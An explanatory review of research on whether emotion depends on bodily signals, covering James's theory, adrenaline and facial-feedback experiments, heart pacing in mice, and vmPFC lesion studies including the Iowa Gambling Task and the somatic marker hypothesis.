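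James argued from a thought experiment. He thought that if we imagined being terrified and then took away the pounding heart, shallow breathing, trembling and goose flesh, only a cold judgement that the situation is dangerous would be left. He admitted that some people who tried this disagreed. He limited the theory to emotions with a distinct bodily expression, leaving aside, for example, the pleasure of solving a problem.

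James said that a person who had lost all bodily sensation but still had strong emotional feelings would refute his theory. A German doctor had already described a 15-year-old apprentice who had no sensation except through one eye and one ear. The boy was ashamed when he soiled his bed, grieved that he could no longer taste a favourite dish, and quarrelled with the hospital attendants. James replied, fairly, that the doctor had seen only the boy's behaviour and had never asked what he felt. He accepted that the theory would be wrong if such a patient explicitly reported the same feelings as before.

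Cannon (1927), in *The James-Lange Theory of Emotions*, raised five objections, mostly about the viscera (internal organs such as the heart and stomach):

- Animals still act emotionally when their viscera can't send signals to the brain. After Charles Sherrington cut these connections in dogs, one of them showed as much anger, joy, disgust and fear as ever.
- The same visceral changes occur in fear and rage, and also in fever, cold and low blood sugar.
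- The viscera have few sensory nerves. Surgeons can cut or burn the gut of a conscious patient without causing discomfort.
- The viscera are too slow. People can react emotionally to a picture within 0.8 seconds, but sweat glands take about 3 seconds to respond.
- Adrenaline produces the visceral changes of strong emotion, but usually no emotion.

Cannon's first objection is weaker than it looks. He conceded that nobody could tell whether the animals felt anything, so the experiments on them have the same limitation as the apprentice's case. The dogs could also still feel their own faces. His fourth objection, about slowness, doesn't apply to the muscles of the face and limbs, which respond quickly, though he argued separately that sensations from muscles lack emotional quality.

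The second objection has held up better. Siegel and colleagues found that heart rate rises about as much in anger as in fear. But the objection is also a problem for Cannon's own theory, which traced emotional feeling to the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Reisenzein and Stephan (2014) argue in *More on James and the Physical Basis of Emotion* that Cannon only moved James's theory into the brain and kept its potentially fatal flaw, that the physiology of different emotions doesn't differ enough. They think James's central claim is very likely false.

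### Adrenaline and the search for an explanation

For the fifth objection, Cannon relied on Gregorio Marañón, who had injected many people with adrenaline. They trembled and their hearts pounded, but most of those who noticed anything like an emotion said they felt only "as if" they were afraid or awaiting a great joy. A few felt a real emotion, usually sorrow, and some of them felt it only if Marañón had first talked with them about their sick children or dead parents.

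Schachter and Singer's two-factor theory explains this pattern by proposing that an emotion needs both arousal and a belief about what caused it. Marañón's patients knew that the injection had caused their arousal, so most of them had no reason to call it fear.

In their 1962 experiment, Schachter and Singer told male students that they were testing how a vitamin affected vision. They injected some with adrenaline and others with salt water. They warned some of the adrenaline group that their hearts might race and their hands might shake, and told others nothing or gave them a false list of side effects. Each student then waited with an accomplice, who either acted silly or acted increasingly annoyed by a questionnaire. If the theory is right, students who couldn't explain their arousal should have taken on the accomplice's mood.

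Students rated their mood on a scale that ran in effect from −4 (very angry) to 4 (very happy). With the cheerful accomplice, students given adrenaline without explanation averaged 1.78, and those who had been warned averaged 0.98, as the theory predicts. But students given salt water averaged 1.61, so unexplained adrenaline had added very little. With the annoyed accomplice, the averages were 1.39 for unexplained adrenaline and 1.63 for salt water, so even the students who were supposed to be angry reported feeling more happy than angry on average.

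In a follow-up to Schachter and Singer's 1962 experiment, Schachter and Ladd Wheeler gave people adrenaline, a placebo or a sedative and showed them a funny film. Replication Index's *Schachter and Singer 1962 the experiment that never happened* (2019) notes that observers saw no significant difference in amusement between the adrenaline and placebo groups. Schachter and Wheeler described the differences between the adrenaline and placebo groups in the earlier experiment as borderline at best.

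In 1979 Gary Marshall and Philip Zimbardo repeated the cheerful half of the experiment. According to the German lecture slides *Emotion/Motivation*, they gave people a placebo, a fixed dose of adrenaline or a larger dose matched to body weight, and misled everyone about the side effects. Adrenaline didn't make people happier, and those on the larger dose tended to feel worse. Unexplained arousal may therefore be somewhat unpleasant in itself, rather than a neutral state that could become any emotion.

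The theory has some empirical support, although Replication Index concludes that it never had any. In *Construct Accessibility and the Misattribution of Arousal*, people saw positive, negative or neutral ideas and then either exercised or sat still. Those who rated their emotions some time after exercising, when they no longer had an obvious explanation for their arousal, gave answers that fitted the theory. In another experiment, researchers gave 26 men individually adjusted doses of adrenaline and showed them film clips. Adrenaline increased fear during the frightening clips, but not anger during the clips meant to cause anger.

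Arousal can thus strengthen some emotions. These experiments do not show that an emotion needs extra arousal to start, since people who received salt water also reported emotions.

### Posing a smile

James thought that if the theory was true, people should be able to produce an emotion by deliberately making the bodily changes that go with it. People can control their faces but not most of their organs. The idea that facial expressions affect feelings is now called the facial feedback hypothesis.

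Someone told to smile may guess what the researcher expects. In 1988 Fritz Strack and colleagues avoided this by asking people to hold a pen in their mouths while they looked at cartoons. Holding it between the teeth produces something like a smile, and holding it with the lips prevents one. People with the pen between their teeth reported more amusement. In 2016, however, 17 laboratories repeated the experiment and found no reliable effect. Some researchers blamed the video cameras the laboratories had added, which could have made people self-conscious. A later analysis of 137 studies of facial feedback found a small average effect, with or without cameras, but the effect varied a great deal.

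Supporters and critics of the hypothesis, including Strack, then designed a new test together. Coles, March and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis*, recruited 3,878 people in 19 countries. The researchers told participants that the study was about how movement affects mental arithmetic. For five seconds at a time, participants made a happy or a neutral face in one of three ways: copying an actor's photograph, moving particular facial muscles, or holding a pen. They then rated their happiness from 1 to 7. The main analysis excluded everyone who showed any sign of having guessed the purpose or who failed other checks, leaving 1,504 people.

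| Task | Extra happiness after the happy face (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a photograph | 0.49 | 0.36 to 0.61 |
| Moving particular muscles | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.56 |
| Holding a pen | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.15 |
| All three together | 0.31 | 0.21 to 0.40 |

When Coles and colleagues relaxed their rules about whom to include, the pen task had a clear but small effect of 0.14 points. They had said in advance that this test would be less demanding, so the pen result remains inconclusive.

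Part of the measured benefit of smiling may arise because the comparison task, holding a neutral face, is dull. Among people who saw no cheerful pictures, moving the smile muscles raised happiness by only 0.20 points more than an unrelated movement, such as tapping a leg. Copying the expression in a photograph still raised happiness by 0.48 points more than the unrelated movement.

Posing a smile increased happiness about as much as looking at mildly pleasant photographs, which added 0.30 points. It didn't noticeably reduce anger or anxiety. This is good evidence that a facial expression can contribute to a feeling, but it counts against the view that the face is the main source of happiness. The results don't show how the expression contributes. People may notice that they are smiling and infer that they are happy, in which case the expression is evidence they use rather than part of the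 feeling. They are less likely to make that inference when the smile comes from holding a pen in the mouth, and that method had the weakest effect.

### Pacing a mouse's heart

Adrenaline affects many organs at once, so even a clear result would not show which organ mattered. Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, found a way to change only the heartbeat. They used a virus to put a light-sensitive protein into the heart muscle of mice. Each mouse wore a small vest with a light that shone through the skin of its chest. Pulses of light drove the heart at 900 beats per minute for half a second in every two seconds. For comparison, 660 beats per minute is within a mouse's normal range.

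Mice spent as much time in a chamber where they had the fast heartbeat as in one where they didn't, so it wasn't unpleasant in itself. But it made them more cautious in exposed places. They avoided the unwalled arms of a raised maze and the centre of an open box. Pacing at 660 beats a minute didn't make them more cautious.

Hsueh and colleagues also trained thirsty mice to press a lever for water. With no risk of shock, the paced mice pressed as readily as the others. When 10% of presses brought a mild shock instead of water, the ordinary mice carried on, while the paced mice slowed down and three of the eight stopped before earning all their rewards. Ordinary mice cut back only when the risk reached 30%. Pacing the heart had changed how the mice weighed water against the risk of shock, though it is unknown whether they felt anxious.

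The researchers then used light to switch off the posterior insula, which had become more active during pacing. All six paced mice finished the task despite the shocks, compared with one of six whose insula was working normally. Switching off part of the prefrontal cortex instead didn't help.

This experiment is the cleanest evidence that a signal from the body can cause emotional behaviour. However, in mice whose hearts were beating naturally, switching off the posterior insula did not reduce caution when the risk of shock was 30%. The posterior insula passed on the effect of an artificially fast heartbeat, but ordinary caution didn't depend on that region.

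### People whose brains receive less from the body

A spinal cord injury blocks many of the signals between the brain and the body below the injury. In 1966 the psychologist George Hohmann, who was himself paralysed, interviewed 25 men with such injuries. As James would have expected, many said their fear and anger had weakened, especially those injured high on the spine, who had lost the most sensation. Some still shouted and swore when someone wronged them, but said the anger lacked its old heat.

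Later evidence was less favourable. In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues compared people with spinal injuries to people with other disabilities and people with none. Those with spinal injuries still reported intense emotions, and many rated some emotions as stronger than before the injury. Hohmann's men were also comparing their present feelings with memories from years earlier, and had since grown older and changed their lives.

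Neither result settles whether feeling requires the body. People with spinal injuries can still feel their faces, hormones still reach their brains through the blood, and the vagus nerve, which carries signals from the heart and gut, doesn't run through the spinal cord.

Damage to both insulae should be a harder test of whether feeling depends on sensing the body, because many researchers consider the insula the main cortical region for that sensing. In 2013 Antonio Damasio, Hanna Damasio and Daniel Tranel described a man who had lost both insulae to a brain infection. He still reported pain, pleasure, hunger, happiness and sadness. He had severe amnesia, so he was a poor judge of whether these feelings had changed, but he clearly still had them, which shows that the insula is not necessary for feeling.

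Signals from the body may reach awareness by routes other than the insula. Sahib Khalsa and colleagues gave a drug that speeds up the heart to another man with damage to both insulae. He noticed his heart racing, although later than healthy people did. When the researchers numbed the skin of the chest, he no longer noticed his heart racing, but healthy people still did. He had apparently been feeling his heart beat against his chest.

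### Interoceptive inference and its measurement

The neuroscientists Anil Seth and Hugo Critchley explain such results with a theory called interoceptive inference. Like Barrett, they think that the brain predicts the body's signals and that an emotional feeling reflects the brain's best explanation of them. For example, if Ruth wrongly believes that her coffee was decaffeinated, she may experience her racing heart as anxiety about a meeting.

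The theory accounts for Marañón's "as if" fear and for mice that ignored a fast heartbeat in safe places. It can also account for feelings that persist after an injury, because the brain could go on predicting signals that no longer arrive. This flexibility is a weakness, because the theory fits whether feeling fades or persists unless researchers say beforehand how much weight the brain will give to its predictions and how much to signals from the body.

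Testing it also requires a good measure of how well people sense their bodies, and the most popular one is poor. In the heartbeat-counting task, people silently count their heartbeats without taking their pulse, while a machine records the true number:

Score = 1 − |recorded beats − counted beats| ÷ recorded beats

Suppose Ruth's heart beats 70 times in a minute. As a nurse, she knows roughly how fast a resting heart beats, so she could feel nothing, guess 63 and score 0.9. A colleague with the same pulse who counts only the 35 beats she is sure of scores 0.5, although she felt every beat she counted. The score therefore depends on knowledge and willingness to guess as well as on sensation. This problem is serious. When Sabine Windmann and colleagues changed the heart rates of people with pacemakers in a 1999 study, the number of beats those people counted hardly changed. If a study finds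 that good heartbeat counters have stronger emotions, the result may therefore reflect how they guess rather than how well they feel their heartbeats.

### Whether feeling requires a body

No experiment has settled whether feeling depends on the body. Adrenaline, smiles and pacing add something to a working body, and injuries remove only some of its signals. Even a person who lost every signal would have a brain that had spent decades learning how fear affects the heart. If that person still felt afraid, it would refute James's view that fear is the feeling of bodily changes as they happen, but not the weaker view that feelings depend on having once had a body to learn from.

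Even if James's theory were true, it would not imply that good choice depends on emotion. James wrote that without bodily feelings people might still see the bear "and judge it best to run", but they would not feel afraid. Reisenzein and Stephan add that, on this theory, the feeling of fear doesn't make people run, because it comes from a bodily reaction that is already under way. Damasio kept James's link between emotion and the body but proposed that bodily signals help people choose, which is why researchers have tested people with reduced bodily feedback on gambling tasks.

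## How damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex changes conduct and preference

Damasio's theory that bodily signals help people choose grew out of work with patients who had damage to the vmPFC, the lower middle part of the frontal lobe. These patients often did well on intelligence tests but ran their lives badly, and many had lost some of their emotional reactions. Losing those reactions may have caused the bad decisions, which would mean that good choice depends on emotion, or the damage may have caused the two problems separately.

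### Phineas Gage

On 13 September 1848, an accidental explosion drove an iron bar more than a metre long through the head of Phineas Gage, a 25-year-old railway foreman in Vermont. The bar entered his left cheek and came out of the top of his skull. He spoke within a few minutes, survived a severe infection and went home ten weeks later.

The main account of what followed is *Recovery from the Passage of an Iron Bar through the Head*, which Gage's doctor, Harlow, presented to a medical society in 1868. Harlow said that Gage had been shrewd, energetic and persistent in carrying out his plans before the accident. Afterwards, he swore, ignored advice and made many plans, dropping each as soon as he had arranged it. His employers refused to make him foreman again, and his friends said he was "no longer Gage".

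Harlow was writing 20 years after the accident. Schleim (2022) explains in *Neuroscience Education Begins With Good Science* that the Harvard surgeon Henry Bigelow had observed Gage for about two months in the winter of 1849–50 and declared him fully recovered in body and mind. Harlow leaned towards phrenology, which assigned character traits to parts of the brain, and Bigelow opposed such theories, so each may have seen what he expected to see.

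Gage's later career also suggests that he partly recovered. He worked for 18 months at a livery stable in New Hampshire, then spent about seven years in Chile, where he cared for horses and drove a six-horse coach. Nobody knows how well he did this work, according to the University of Akron's *The Phineas Gage story*, but a man who dropped every plan would have struggled to keep doing it for so long. He died in 1860 after a series of seizures.

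Many later writers portrayed Gage as a drunk, a bully or a drifter, though Harlow doesn't mention drinking. Schleim checked 25 journal articles about the case and found that 13 described Gage as behaving somewhat like a psychopath, while only four mentioned his recovery.

Gage's case is weak evidence about emotion in particular. Harlow reported that Gage became very fond of children, horses and dogs, and didn't describe him as lacking feelings. *Mapping Connectivity Damage in the Case of Phineas Gage* points to severe damage to the fibres that connect brain regions, so the loss of one region may not explain the changes in him. *E.L., a modern-day Phineas Gage* describes a man with an injury remarkably similar to Gage's who showed no such changes in emotion or behaviour over eight years of testing.

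### Patient E.V.R.

E.V.R. is a better documented case. In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) report that he was happily married with two children and a leader in his community before surgeons removed a large tumour from behind his forehead. The operation destroyed the orbital and lower inner parts of both frontal lobes. Afterwards, he went bankrupt in a business venture with a disreputable partner, lost several jobs and divorced twice. Eslinger and Damasio (1985) reported that his measured intelligence was still superior, so people thought he was faking. His behaviour had not improved after eight years.

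E.V.R. also struggled with small decisions. He could spend hours choosing a restaurant, comparing menus, seating and atmosphere, and driving to each one to see how busy it was. Damasio thought that E.V.R. could reason about his options but no longer had the feelings that make one of them seem better. E.V.R.'s indecision fits that explanation, but it would also fit a non-emotional problem with comparing values.

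When researchers later gave E.V.R. made-up social problems, he could suggest solutions and predict their consequences. He could still judge what would be good to do, but in his own life he often didn't do it. This is why such patients interest philosophers who argue about whether moral judgements must motivate people.

Other patients resembled E.V.R. In 1975, two clinicians coined the term "pseudopsychopathy" for patients with frontal damage who behaved rather like psychopaths despite near-normal test scores (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017). No laboratory test could detect the problem until Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed a gambling task for it, reported in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994).

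### Damage in infancy

E.V.R. had decades to learn how to behave before his operation. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults whose brain damage came too early for that. One, a woman, was run over by a car at 15 months old. The other, a man, had a frontal tumour removed at three months old. Both came from stable families and had well-adjusted siblings.

The man managed to finish school but did worse once he lost its daily structure. He spent his days watching television and listening to music, ran up large debts, stole clumsily and couldn't keep a job. His mood was mostly neutral, with short outbursts of anger.

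In these respects, he resembled people whose damage occurred in adulthood. But while E.V.R. could still explain social rules, these two patients reasoned about moral problems like much younger children, mostly in terms of avoiding punishment. People may therefore need the vmPFC to learn moral rules but not to remember them. If the region supports this learning by making people feel bad when they hurt someone, an adult's values could depend on past emotions even if those values persist without new ones.

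Two patients are too few to support such a broad claim, and a third complicates the comparison. *Early bilateral and massive compromise of the frontal lobes* describes an eight-year-old with damage to nearly all of both frontal lobes who had trouble with self-control and abstract thinking but kept many social and emotional abilities. Problems could still appear later, since Anderson's male patient got worse only after he left school.

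### Moral dilemmas

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested whether adults with vmPFC damage judge right and wrong differently. Their six patients had IQs from 84 to 143 and normal everyday mood. But their skin conductance hardly responded to disturbing pictures, and they showed little empathy, embarrassment or guilt in their personal lives. Koenigs and colleagues compared them with 12 people who had other brain damage and 12 who had none.

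The patients and both comparison groups read 50 short scenarios and said whether they would do what each one proposed. In some, they could save several people by harming someone directly, for example by pushing one person off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar from hitting five. In others, the harm was less direct, such as diverting the boxcar towards one person. The groups gave similar answers about indirect harm. In 13 difficult cases of direct harm, the odds that a patient would approve were about five times as high as in either comparison group. However, all the patients rejected actions such as abandoning a baby to avoid caring for it.

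Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, objected that many of the scenarios did not set the best overall outcome against a moral duty. They asked five moral philosophers to classify the scenarios, and the philosophers accepted only eight of the 13 difficult cases. Koenigs and colleagues then reanalysed their data using this classification. The table gives the percentage of answers that approved the action.

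| Reason for breaking a duty | vmPFC damage | Other brain damage | No brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better overall outcome | 71% | 49% | 51% |
| Self-interest | 6% | 10% | 2% |

The difference in judgement therefore remains despite the objection, at least in these six patients. It is less clear that a lack of emotion explains it. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites an experiment that supports this explanation. Healthy people who sweated more in response to a dilemma were less willing to approve the harm, while patients with vmPFC damage approved it without any such response. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite pattern in patients with damage to the hippocampus, a region needed for memory. These patients were more aroused than usual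 and less willing to harm one person to save others.

But patients with vmPFC damage do not always react less emotionally. In the ultimatum game, they turned down unfair offers more often than other people did, apparently because they got angry. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that reduced emotion alone can't explain both results. It also notes that people won or lost real money in the game, whereas the dilemmas were imaginary.

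The patients' answers could also reflect a narrow focus on outcomes. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, they tend to judge actions by their outcomes and overlook intentions, even when the harm was accidental or an attempt to harm someone failed. Someone who thinks mainly about outcomes will often favour saving five people over one, whether or not they feel horror at pushing someone.

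Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia*, studied a gradual form of damage. They asked 23 people with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia, which can change personality and social behaviour, and 20 people with Alzheimer's disease to choose between different amounts of money and electric shocks. The participant always got the money, but in some choices a stranger would get the shocks. The model behind the analysis was:

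Value of the more painful option = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

Here κ measures how much the person minds causing harm. For example, an offer of $6 extra for four extra shocks has a value of 1 for someone with a κ of 0.5, who accepts it, and −1 for someone with a κ of 0.7, who refuses. People with frontotemporal dementia minded shocks less than those with Alzheimer's disease did, whether the shocks were for the stranger or for themselves. The participants knew that nobody would receive any shocks.

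### Unstable and incoherent preferences

In 2007 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah asked patients to choose between pairs of foods, colours or famous people. Those with vmPFC damage were more likely than others to make circular choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and then C over A. In 2011 Nathalie Camille and colleagues also found more inconsistent choices after such damage when people chose between combinations of goods at different prices.

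These results seemed to show that people need the vmPFC to have transitive preferences, meaning that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. But a person can choose A over B, B over C and C over A for two different reasons. They may reliably have those circular preferences, or they may have a transitive order of preference at every moment but keep changing it.

Suppose three people choose repeatedly between milk, dark and white chocolate, and each pair comes up 15 times.

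| | Stable | Unstable | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk over dark | 15 (100%) | 12 (80%) | 12 (80%) |
| Dark over white | 15 (100%) | 12 (80%) | 12 (80%) |
| Milk over white | 15 (100%) | 9 (60%) | 3 (20%) |
| First two rates minus the third | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1 | 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 1.4 |

The unstable person ranks milk above dark 80% of the time and dark above white 80% of the time. Each ranking is absent only 20% of the time, so both must hold at least 60% of the time. If this person always has some consistent order in mind, milk also ranks above white whenever both hold. They should therefore choose milk over white at least 60% of the time, and they do. The incoherent person chooses milk over white only 20% of the time, which no mixture of consistent orders could produce.

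The general rule is called the triangle inequality. If P(A over B) is the probability of choosing A over B, then for any three options:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

Counting circular choices can't replace this test. If the unstable person in the example makes each choice once, they have about a 26% chance of choosing milk over dark, dark over white and white over milk, even though their preferences are never circular at any one moment.

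Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, applied the test to 13 people with vmPFC damage, 10 with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe and 20 healthy people. Participants chose between five artworks, five brands of chocolate and five gambles. Each pair came up 15 times, usually over two sessions about a week apart. The researchers tested each person's choices separately in each category:

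| Group | Tests | Significant violations |
|---|---|---|
| vmPFC damage | 39 | 0 |
| Other frontal damage | 30 | 1 |
| No brain damage | 60 | 5 |

In a study by Yu and colleagues, patients with vmPFC damage chose less consistently than healthy people. The researchers fitted a model in which evidence for each option builds up, with random noise, until the person decides. The noise averaged 0.12 in the vmPFC group, 0.09 in healthy people and 0.07 in people with other frontal damage. In a separate set of choices, each presented only once, the vmPFC group made circular choices (such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) 9.9% of the time, compared with 5.7% for healthy people. But the group with other frontal damage did so 9.1% of the time, so the inconsistency in that set was not specific to vmPFC damage.

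Yu and colleagues conclude that people need the vmPFC for reliable preferences but not for transitive ones. The evidence supports the conclusion about reliability well, but people who choose erratically can pass the transitivity test more easily. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would pass, since 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is only 0.5. So would someone with weak, circular preferences who chose A over B 60% of the time, B over C 60% of the time and A over C 40% of the time. Noisier choices could therefore hide some incoherence.

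This matters more for some patients than for others. One patient chose their favourite artwork over each of the others at least 93% of the time, so that one preference was firm. Another chose the artwork they generally ranked higher only 53% to 73% of the time, which is not much better than chance.

The options were also deliberately close in value, which makes changes of mind more likely and makes them matter less. The experiment can't show whether the patients would have been equally unsteady about a job or a marriage. Unstable preferences can still be expensive, even if they are never circular. If Ruth moved from the ward to the school and back whenever her ranking changed, she would pay for each move.

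### Patience and the influence of others

Unsteady choices do not always follow damage in this area. Su, Garvert and colleagues (2025), in *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, studied 33 people with damage to the medial prefrontal cortex, which includes the vmPFC and the region above it. Participants chose between a smaller sum now and a larger one later. Researchers often describe such choices with this formula:

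Present value = amount ÷ (1 + *k* × delay)

A higher *k* means less patience. If *k* is 0.01 per day, £100 in 30 days is worth about £77 now. If *k* is 0.05, it is worth only £40.

People with medial prefrontal damage were less patient than healthy people, but so were people with damage elsewhere in the brain. When Su and colleagues compared the exact locations of the injuries, they linked impatience to damage in parts of the vmPFC and the lower striatum. They also estimated how much each person's discount rate (*k*) varied. It was not clearly more variable in the medial prefrontal group than in healthy people, and it varied most in people with damage elsewhere. The variability that Yu and colleagues found may therefore depend on the kind of choice or the exact location of the damage.

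Participants then learned the preferences of two strangers (actually computer simulations), one less patient than themselves and one more patient, before making their own choices again. The medial prefrontal group moved further towards the impatient stranger's preferences than healthy people did. This larger shift was associated with damage above the vmPFC, not in it. A person's preferences can thus be consistent from one choice to the next and still be easily influenced by someone else.

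In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) asked whether patients care who gets a reward. They tested 28 people with vmPFC damage, 21 with other brain damage and 124 with none. Participants chose between two symbols, one of which gave points 75% of the time and the other 25%. The points became money for the participant or for a stranger, or were worth nothing.

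People in both comparison groups chose the better symbol more often when they earned money for themselves than when the points were worthless. Those with vmPFC damage did equally well in both cases. They did worse when playing for the stranger than for nobody, choosing the better symbol only 57% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing. They could evidently learn which symbol was better, so a general learning problem doesn't explain the results. A lack of concern for others would explain the poor results for the stranger, but not why earning money for themselves made no difference. The patients also rated their own empathy about as highly as other people rated theirs.

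Scheffer and colleagues tested whether people with vmPFC damage avoid empathy when they can. In 40 trials, 13 patients chose between focusing on a refugee child's feelings and describing the child's appearance. They chose feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for people with other brain damage and 37% for healthy people. In a second task, participants could report either their own reaction to a picture or another person's, and all three groups chose the other person's about a third of the time.

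The researchers had expected patients to choose empathy less often. The groups were so small that they could have missed a modest difference, and they didn't test how well the patients understood other people's feelings. Someone could also be willing to think about a child's feelings in a laboratory and still do nothing when a friend is crying. E.V.R. had a similar gap between what he could say about social problems and how he lived.

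### What else the damage takes away

The extent of vmPFC damage varies between patients. Fellows (2007), in *Advances in understanding ventromedial prefrontal function*, lists burst aneurysms, head injuries and tumours as common causes. Of the 13 patients studied by Yu and colleagues, five had had a burst aneurysm or similar bleeding, two a stroke, and six surgery to remove a tumour. These conditions can affect different tissue around the vmPFC.

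Patients with this damage are rare, so researchers often recruit them from the same registries. Both Koenigs et al. and Scheffer et al. worked with patients at the University of Iowa, where Damasio had done much of the earlier research. The two 2025 studies of learning and patience shared several authors. Some patients may therefore appear in more than one study, which would make the findings less independent than they look.

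The damage also affects abilities other than emotion. Two of the six patients in the moral-dilemma study had below-normal memory scores. Yu and colleagues suggest that the vmPFC may help people remember their earlier choices, which would keep their choices consistent even if the region did nothing to produce feelings. Damage to the hippocampus also makes choices less consistent, although the hippocampal patients in the study by McCormick and colleagues had stronger emotional reactions than usual. To test whether lost emotion makes preferences unstable, researchers would need to measure both in the same patients and check whether those with the weakest emotional reactions change their minds most often. Yu and colleagues did not measure emotional reactions.

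## The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis

According to Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, patients such as E.V.R. make ruinous decisions because their emotional reactions are weak. Much of the evidence for and against the hypothesis comes from a card game, the Iowa Gambling Task.

### How a somatic marker is supposed to work

Suppose Ruth once worked for a nursing agency that kept cancelling her shifts, and she is now thinking about agency work again. On the account that Damasio (1996) gave in *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex*, her brain goes through roughly these steps:

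1. **Learning.** The cancelled shifts made Ruth feel sick with worry. Her vmPFC stored a link between agency work and that bodily state. The link contains neither the facts nor the feeling, only a way of bringing the feeling back.
2. **Reactivation.** When Ruth considers agency work, she recalls facts about it. At about the same time, the link sets off her earlier emotional reaction through regions such as the amygdala.
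3. **A bodily pattern.** In the "body loop", her stomach really tightens and her brain senses the change. In the "as-if" loop, the vmPFC signals directly to regions that represent the body, such as the insula. They take on the pattern they would have if her stomach had tightened, although it hasn't.
4. **Marking.** The pattern occurs together with her thought of agency work and marks that option as bad. If she notices it, it works as an alarm. If she doesn't, it can still bias her choice.
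5. **Narrowing.** Ruth drops the agency and thinks carefully only about the ward and the school.

Markers therefore assist reasoning rather than replace it. Damasio thinks that without them, all the options look about equally good, and the person has to work through the consequences of each. That is slow and prone to error, which would fit with E.V.R. taking hours to choose a restaurant.

Damasio suspects that people use the as-if loop more often than the body loop. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because someone could have a somatic marker without any change in the body.

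### The four decks

Players start with a loan of $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins money, and some cards also carry a loss. Nobody tells the players how the decks differ or when the game will end. The table uses the order of cards given in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*

| Deck | Win per card | Losses in the first ten cards | Net after eight cards | Net after ten cards |
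|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250, $350 | +$150 | $1,000 − $1,250 = −$250 |
| B | $100 | $1,250 | +$800 | $1,000 − $1,250 = −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 | $500 − $250 = +$250 |
| D | $50 | $250 | +$400 | $500 − $250 = +$250 |

Decks A and B are bad in the long run, and C and D are good. At these rates, 100 cards from the bad decks would lose $2,500, more than the loan. However, deck B looks very profitable for its first eight cards.

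Exact calculation is difficult during play. Bechara and colleagues asked healthy people with superior memory and intelligence to think aloud and keep track of the losses, and none could give the net result for each deck.

### The Iowa results

In 1994 Bechara and colleagues compared E.V.R. and six similar patients with 44 healthy people. Everyone tried all the decks at first. The healthy people then moved towards C and D, while the patients kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played as well as the healthy group. E.V.R. played three more times over the following months and never improved.

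The patients might have chosen badly because they craved large wins or did not mind losses. Bechara and colleagues tested this with a version of the task in which the good decks brought large immediate losses but even larger gains later. The patients did badly on this version too. The researchers concluded that the patients were guided by immediate prospects, whether gains or losses.

For *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996), the Iowa researchers recorded skin conductance responses (SCRs) from seven patients with prefrontal damage and 12 healthy people. In their critical review *The somatic marker hypothesis* (2006), Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence report that both groups sweated after wins and losses. After a while, the healthy people also began to sweat in the seconds before they chose a card, and they sweated more before choosing from a bad deck. The patients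 never developed these anticipatory SCRs.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1997), in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, stopped ten healthy people and six patients about every ten cards to ask what they knew. The healthy people had apparently begun to sweat ahead of bad choices, and to prefer the good decks, before they had any hunch about the decks. They had a hunch by about card 50, and most had a clear idea by about card 80. The roughly 30% who never worked the game out still chose well. Half of the patients chose badly even though they had worked it out.

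If these results hold up, bodily signals can guide people's choices before they know which options are better, and knowing this without such signals may not be enough to choose well.

### How much the players know

The Iowa researchers had asked broad questions, such as "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game." People answering such questions may not mention a suspicion they aren't sure of. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, gave 20 students those questions and another 20 a detailed questionnaire. The second group rated each deck from −10 to 10, estimated what it paid, and named the deck they would pick if they could use only one.

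The two groups played about equally well, so people hadn't learned the game from the extra questions. At every check, starting after card 20, most students in the detailed group could identify one of the two decks that had paid them best so far. Students reported the right strategy more reliably than they followed it, and those who chose well could almost always identify one of these decks.

Maia and McClelland did not measure sweating, and they accept that people may know something without using it to choose. They argue that unconscious markers are not needed to explain why healthy people play well. They also note that in the 1997 experiment, the evidence for good choices before the hunch stage was not statistically significant. In a follow-up, Maia and McClelland (2005) wrote that the evidence for sweating before that stage was not significant either.

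Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005) that the hypothesis is about emotion, and that both markers and knowledge of the decks can be conscious. They also reasonably asked why the patients who knew that a deck was bad didn't sweat, if sweating merely follows from that knowledge.

Maia and McClelland had already suggested an answer, which is that the damage may prevent knowledge from influencing either behaviour or sweating. That is possible, but nobody had shown it. The Iowa group's reply saved the hypothesis but gave up its most surprising prediction. Dunn and colleagues think the reply was a retreat from the group's earlier position, which stressed unconscious signals.

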